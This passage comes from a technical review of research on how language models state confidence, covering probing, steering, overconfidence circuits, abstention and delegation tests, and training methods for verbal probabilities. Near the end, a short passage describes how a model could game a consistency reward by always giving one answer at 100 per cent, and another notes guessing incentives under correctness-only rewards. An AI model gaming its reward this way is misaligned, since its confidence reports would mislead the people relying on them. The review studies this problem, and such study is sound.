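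Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give similar outputs. If one probe reads only the first number in each activation vector, another reads only the second, and those numbers correlate at 0.9, the probes' predictions also correlate at 0.9, although their cosine similarity is zero. Miao and Ungar address part of this problem by comparing groups of ten directions rather than single directions. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random groups.

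A second method of finding the directions gave different numbers. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for low and high accuracy. When the model only had to rate its chances, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem distorts the rating. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything, so the change must have come from the instruction to solve the problem.

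They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. For each question, the probe estimated the model's chance of success, and the researchers steered the activations by the amount that would make the model state that figure on average. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The improvement confirms that the activations contain useful information about accuracy. It doesn't show that the model can read that information itself, because the researchers trained the probe on correct and incorrect answers, and the steering made the model repeat the probe's estimate.

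### What raises confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They asked two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, a factual question and then their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they repeated the confidence question with the correct answer in its place. This sometimes raised the model's confidence and sometimes made no difference. The researchers traced the cases where confidence fell sharply, meaning the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

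A small set of components in the middle and late layers produced most of the effect. In the Qwen model, just 3,000 of about 528,000 connections reproduced at least 70 per cent of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Removing the corresponding connections from either model eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of that preference. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on one set of questions were also among the top ten on the two other sets. The components responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

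When Zhao and colleagues weakened the ten components, the ECE on questions about lesser-known facts fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. Some of this improvement may come from the models stating lower confidence overall. Llama's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.161 after the intervention. A model that was right a fifth of the time and stated 20 per cent for every answer would score almost the same, 0.16. The researchers evaluated the change with ECE, the Brier score and calibration curves, none of which isolates how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

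### Acting on confidence without stating it

If confidence guides a model's choices, researchers can study it through those choices without trusting the number the model states. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the calibrated probability of its chosen option. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7 per cent right.

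The probability from the first round predicted abstention in the second. When it rose by 0.1, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and question difficulty added little to the prediction after controlling for this probability. However, the probability alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. In a separate prompt, the researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. In all four models, the rating and the probability each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, and the two correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. The rating helped predict abstention even though it was worse than the probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

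To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with vectors for high and low confidence. It abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent under the strongest push towards high. The size of this effect is less informative than it looks, because adding the vector is close to making the abstain option more or less likely directly. The vector came from the last position of the prompt, where the network chooses its answer, and it contrasted questions by how far the probability of the best option exceeded the probability of abstaining. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered also hardly depended on how many it answered. It was 59.2 per cent when Gemma answered a third of the questions and 53.7 per cent when it answered 93 per cent, so the steered model wasn't very good at choosing which questions to answer.

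In the same model, a probe at the colon before the answer explained 39 per cent of the variance in stated ratings and 58 per cent of the variance in calibrated probability. In the trivia experiments, the corresponding colon held much less information about the rating, and altering it had no effect. The difference may arise because a multiple-choice prompt lists the options before the colon, so the network can evaluate them by then, while in open trivia there is no answer to evaluate yet.

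The Delegate Game, described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, dispenses with ratings and abstention prompts. A model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose record it has seen, with the aim of getting as many right answers for the team as possible. The researchers already know from an earlier test which questions the model gets right. They score its choices with the Matthews correlation, which for this purpose is

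score = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of questions the model answers that it had previously got right, and *b* is the number it answers that it had previously got wrong. The corresponding numbers for questions it delegates are *c* and *d*. A score of 1 means the model chooses perfectly, and 0 means its choices are unrelated to what it knows.

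Most of the frontier models tested scored significantly above zero, and the best score was 0.32. A model that can answer 50 of 100 questions would score 0.32 by keeping 33 of those 50 and 17 of the other 50. The researchers treat even this score as close to an upper limit on how much the models use an internal signal, because a model can also judge its chances from features such as the length of a question. After they controlled for some of these features, five models still showed, on all four question sets, a significant link between which questions they could answer and which they delegated. Models also followed outward signs of difficulty that did not predict their own performance.

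A companion test, the Second Chance Game, bears more directly on a model's knowledge of its own outputs. The model sees a multiple-choice question again without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To comply, it has to work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often in this game than when told only that their first answer had been lost. When they switched, the four models that return probabilities chose the option ranked second in their original distribution 44 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random choice among the other three options. This is consistent with the models recomputing their preferences and avoiding the top one. However, two of the four also had more spread-out probabilities in the game, so a general increase in randomness could explain their switching.

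### Self-assessment, guesswork or habit

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the evidence from Gemma as showing real self-assessment, separate from the process that produced the answer. The ordering of the layers, the swaps and the weak link to token probabilities all fit this interpretation. But it may not be self-assessment, because the network rated whether an answer in its prompt suited the question, and it could do the same for an answer from another source. Copies of a model that differ only in their random seed would help test this, as they would in tests of self-prediction. If each copy's rating of the same answer followed its own success rate on the question, that would favour self-assessment.

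If a model guessed its confidence from surface features of the question and answer, many of the same findings would appear, including a state at the line break that carries confidence from one run to another. No experiment here rules this out. The regressions on Gemma's ratings controlled for token probabilities but not for the text, and models in the Delegate Game relied on outward signs of difficulty. The strongest evidence for this explanation would be another model's ratings of Gemma's answers matching Gemma's ratings about as well as Gemma's own repeat ratings do, a ceiling of 0.63. A small classifier that saw only the words and did as well as the line-break activations would be equally strong evidence.

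Stated confidence could also be partly a learned habit of sounding sure whatever the answer. The compact circuit that Zhao and colleagues found fits this explanation, since it is nearly the same for different kinds of question and depends little on whether the answer is right. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because scrambling the answer dropped Gemma's rating to the bottom of the scale. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the circuit before and after post-training. Finding it only afterwards would favour a learned habit. Miao and Ungar's results make it unlikely that post-training completely changes how models produce stated confidence, since confidence vectors from base models also moved the stated confidence of their post-trained versions.

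A simpler test uses stories that settle how certain a reader should be. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a pencil that is in a red, white or blue box. One version rules out red and white, so the pencil is in the blue box. The other rules out only white, so the pencil might be in the blue box. The researchers compare how Qwen3-4B responds by choosing words such as "might", by abstaining and by giving a number. The two versions differ by a few words and need no outside knowledge, so an equally high number for both would suggest that the model gives high numbers out of habit. If the model still hedged in words, the habit would be limited to its numbers.

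## Training models to state probabilities

If models state high probabilities partly out of habit, further training might change that. Researchers have tried this since 2022, but nearly all of them trained models to state the chance that an answer is correct. Very few trained a model to state how likely it was to give that answer, which requires different training labels.

### Being right and repeating an answer

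Suppose a model answers 100 questions about minor historical figures. It gives the same answer to each question in 90 per cent of samples, and that answer is right for 60 of the questions. Training the model to predict whether its answers are correct should teach it to write "60 per cent" next to these answers, while training it to predict how often it gives them should teach it to write "90 per cent".

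Correctness and frequency differ most as training targets when a model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and compared each answer with three more samples. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight. These counts are tiny, but they show the conflict. For such answers, training on correctness would push the stated probability towards zero, while training on frequency would push it towards 100 per cent.

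### Why squared error teaches the true rate

A training example doesn't contain the true probability that an answer is right. It shows only whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). Squared error, also called the Brier loss, can still teach the rate. If answers of some kind are right 60 per cent of the time and the model states the probability *q*, then

expected loss = 0.6 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.4 × *q*² = (*q* − 0.6)² + 0.24

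The last form shows that the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6. The remaining 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and it remains whatever number the model states. The same formula works for frequency if the outcome is whether a fresh sample gives the same answer.

| Stated probability | Squared error, right 60% of the time | Squared error, repeated 90% of the time | Absolute error, right 60% of the time |
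|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The last column shows that under absolute error, the model does best by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Absolute error is therefore not a proper scoring rule, the statistical term for a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true rate.

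### The first attempts

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on arithmetic. They grouped addition and subtraction problems by number of digits and format, then labelled every question in a group with the percentage of that group GPT-3 answered correctly. This method would give an easy problem such as 10 × 10 a low label if GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication, a flaw they acknowledge. They kept GPT-3's original answers fixed and trained only the stated confidence that followed each answer.

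They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The scores are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Source of the probability | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
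| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated probability did best on questions with several correct answers. Token probability is a poor guide on these questions because the model can divide its probability among them. On multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than giving the same probability every time. It was also underconfident on the questions with several answers, which GPT-3 got right far more often than the training questions. It seemed able to write only percentages that had appeared in its training data.

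Lin and colleagues also had GPT-3 state its confidence in words. Five arbitrary names, including "john" and "sam", worked very slightly better as labels than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the model evidently learned what the labels meant from the examples. Putting fifty examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on thousands, which suggests that GPT-3 already represented something related to its chances of answering correctly.

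Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer. For each question, they sampled many answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The logarithmic loss they used is a proper scoring rule, so the loss on that question is lowest when the model predicts two thirds. The models' predictions partly generalized to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated there.

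These labels measure how often the model's samples are right on a single question, which differs from both numbers in the history example. The label would be about 90 per cent when the usual answer is right and at most 10 per cent when it is wrong. To match the labels exactly, a model would have to distinguish the questions where its usual answer is right from those where it is wrong. The prediction also came from an extra output attached to the network, not from the model's text. Kadavath and colleagues had tried having the model write a percentage, but saw no major gain and dropped the idea.

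### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied squared error to the written number itself. The model answers a question and then writes its confidence. At that point, the researchers take the logits for the permitted confidence tokens, such as 0 to 100, and apply the softmax to those alone. This gives a probability *q* for each level *i*. With *N* as the highest level and *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

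loss = sum over levels *i* of *q* of *i* × (*y* − *i*/*N*)²

Suppose the model gives "100" a probability of 0.7, "50" a probability of 0.2 and "0" a probability of 0.1. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75. If it is right, the loss is 0.15. For answers that are right 60 per cent of the time, the average loss is 0.39, compared with 0.24 for a model that always wrote "60".

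Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level nearest the true rate. The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for each level, so moving weight to the best level always lowers it. A perfectly trained model would therefore write the same number every time for the same question and answer, whatever the temperature.

The method needs only one answer per question. Li and colleagues used 2,000 training questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires several steps of reasoning, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. They then tested three models on HotpotQA and on four sets of questions that they hadn't used in training, covering trivia, school mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. These are averages over all five:

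| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Calibration improved more than ranking. On HotpotQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041, but it was 0.231 when the researchers trained the model on school mathematics instead. The probabilities it learned to state therefore depended partly on the training questions. Llama also became slightly less accurate on most of the question sets, and its accuracy fell from 71.1 to 66.8 per cent on the questions that need implicit reasoning.

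Much of the information needed to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct was available before training. Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with the probability that the original Llama gave to the word "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. That probability had an average AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674, but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.343. Training mostly taught the model to state this existing signal in words and corrected its scale.

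### Distilling ten answers into one number

ConfTuner learns from one outcome per question. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a more informative label. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7 per cent of 1,000 held-out trivia questions, although it got only 57.2 per cent of them right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554.

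Cacioli published a plan in advance that specified which results would end the project. Gemma answered each of 2,000 other questions ten times at temperature 0.7. Each question's confidence label depended on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for all ten. To avoid training Gemma on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right.

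Training lowered AUROC to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6 per cent, and Gemma then stated near-maximum confidence on 98.4 per cent of questions. Under the plan's rules, this result counted as "Stop". The filter had removed nearly every example with a low label, so Gemma could do well in training by writing "95" every time.

After seeing this result, Cacioli removed the filter and labelled the change exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for the entropy of the model's first answer token. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence labels stayed at 0.501, so the labels mattered. But Gemma had learned only two numbers. It wrote "5" on 494 questions, of which it got 22.3 per cent right, and "95" on 498, of which it got 77.1 per cent right. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but "5" was about 17 percentage points too low and "95"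 about 18 points too high.

The paper describes this as distilling self-consistency, but the labels are based on how many answers were correct, not how many matched. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its label was 5 per cent, while a label based on agreement would have been near 95. The ten-sample signal has a reported AUROC of 0.999 because it is also based on correctness. Computing it requires the answer key, so it can't be used on questions with unknown answers.

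### Reinforcement learning on correctness

Reinforcement learning samples replies, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* notes that rewarding only correct answers gives a model an incentive to guess when it is uncertain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore had models write an answer and the probability that it was correct, and combined the reward for correctness with a Brier penalty.

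With a Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a probability of zero. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, stated honestly, would incur an average penalty of 0.24. Adding one point for a right answer fixes this if the point and the penalty have equal weight. The expected reward for an answer that is right with probability *p*, and stated as such, is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is 0.36 for the honest answer and zero for the one that is certain to be wrong. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

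*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes using a similar reward to train models to state their confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested CalibSFT, a supervised method, on models that reason before answering. The researchers grouped several replies by answer and averaged the confidence stated in the largest group. Measured this way, training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions like those used in training, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones.

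### Training on the model's own consistency

Far less work uses a model's own output frequencies as the training target. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of the field, lists half a dozen ways to train stated confidence but only two methods for matching it to the model's own consistency, one of which uses prompts. No published work appears to train a model to state the token probability of its own output. The nearest examples train models to predict features of their own replies or to sample from a requested distribution.

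In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) estimated a model's confidence in an answer by sampling from the model, converted the estimate into a hedging phrase, and added the phrase to the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these hedged answers. Because the answers came from the model's own distribution, the training should teach it to hedge without changing what it claims.

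In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a numerical probability after each sentence of a reply. They sampled 32 replies to each question during training and used a second model to help estimate how consistently the samples supported each sentence. The reward was higher when the stated probability was close to that consistency. The models also received smaller rewards for correct answers, calibration against correctness, and the right format.

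They also asked the model to predict what share of its stated probabilities would fall within 0.1 of the measured consistency. If a reply was already more faithful than average, an accurate prediction increased its reward further. The multiplier was

1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

A perfect prediction gives 2, and a prediction of 0.9 when the actual share was 0.5 gives 1.84. The multiplier also raises the weight of faithfulness in the whole reward, which could account for some of its benefit.

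Liu and colleagues scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 over ten sets of questions. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84, and the same training without the multiplier raised it to 0.77. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with the multiplier but fell to 0.51 without it. This is the best evidence so far that training can bring stated numbers close to a model's own consistency. But the target is agreement in meaning between sampled sentences, so the results don't show that a model can tell a token probability of 0.09 from one of 0.2.

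### The distribution moves during training

The same weights produce the answer and the stated probability, so training a model to state probabilities can also change its answers. Gemma's accuracy fell by 7.5 points even in the version that worked, and Llama's rose from 31 to 41 per cent when Liu and colleagues trained it. A label that was right for the original model may therefore be wrong for the trained one.

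Training is more likely to make labels for frequency out of date than labels for correctness. If a model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the label "right" stays true however the model changes, but the label "90 per cent", for how often it gives that answer, becomes wrong once training makes the answer more or less common. Liu and colleagues therefore remeasure consistency as training proceeds. Cacioli suggests training the model to reproduce its original answers word for word and add only a number. Another option would be to train only a small set of added weights, as several of these studies did, and switch them on only while the model writes its report.

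A model rewarded for matching its stated probability to how often it gives an answer can also earn the reward by changing its answers to fit its report, for example by always giving the same answer and stating 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues found good agreement at every level of consistency, including low ones, so their models hadn't simply done this.

### The settings change what the number means

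Temperature affects the accuracy of a learned probability much as it affects a requested coin flip. Suppose training has taught a model to state 90 per cent when it gives the answer a token probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1. As a statement of how often the model gives that answer, 90 per cent is right only at *T* = 1, because the answer appears in 99 per cent of samples at *T* = 0.5 and 75 per cent at *T* = 2. The chance that a given answer is correct doesn't depend on the temperature, although the model's average accuracy may.

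Other sampling settings can affect the training labels unnoticed. Liu and colleagues sampled Llama's replies for training with min-p, which removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, here a tenth. If the network gave one answer a probability of 0.92 and the other 0.08, min-p would remove the second, and the measured consistency would be 100 per cent. A model trained on that label would learn to describe the combined behaviour of the network and this sampler.

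### Learning the question instead of the model

A trained model may also learn which kinds of question go with which percentages. Lin and colleagues gave all questions of the same type the same label, so a model could have learned the task perfectly by recognizing the type and writing the matching percentage, without any access to its own probabilities.

To test for this, they fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format of each question. On multiplication and division, its squared error was 0.177, clearly worse than the 0.127 for the confidence GPT-3 stated in words. On questions with several correct answers, the simple model did nearly as well as the fine-tuned GPT-3, with an error of 0.297 against 0.290.

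ConfTuner provides stronger evidence that useful confidence ratings don't require access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers without seeing GPT-4o's activations. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own ratings. This shows that a model can learn to predict correctness from the question and answer alone, but not that an outside model has better information, because GPT-4o had no such training.

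The results on consistency leave the same possibility open. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on examples from ten sets of questions, with the measured consistency written after every sentence. They then applied reinforcement learning on only one set, and they emphasize that the models improved on all ten. But the models had already seen during fine-tuning which kinds of question tended to go with which numbers.

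Training a second model on the same labels would help separate these explanations, especially on questions that are all of one type but for which the first model's frequencies still vary widely. Binder and colleagues used this control for self-prediction.
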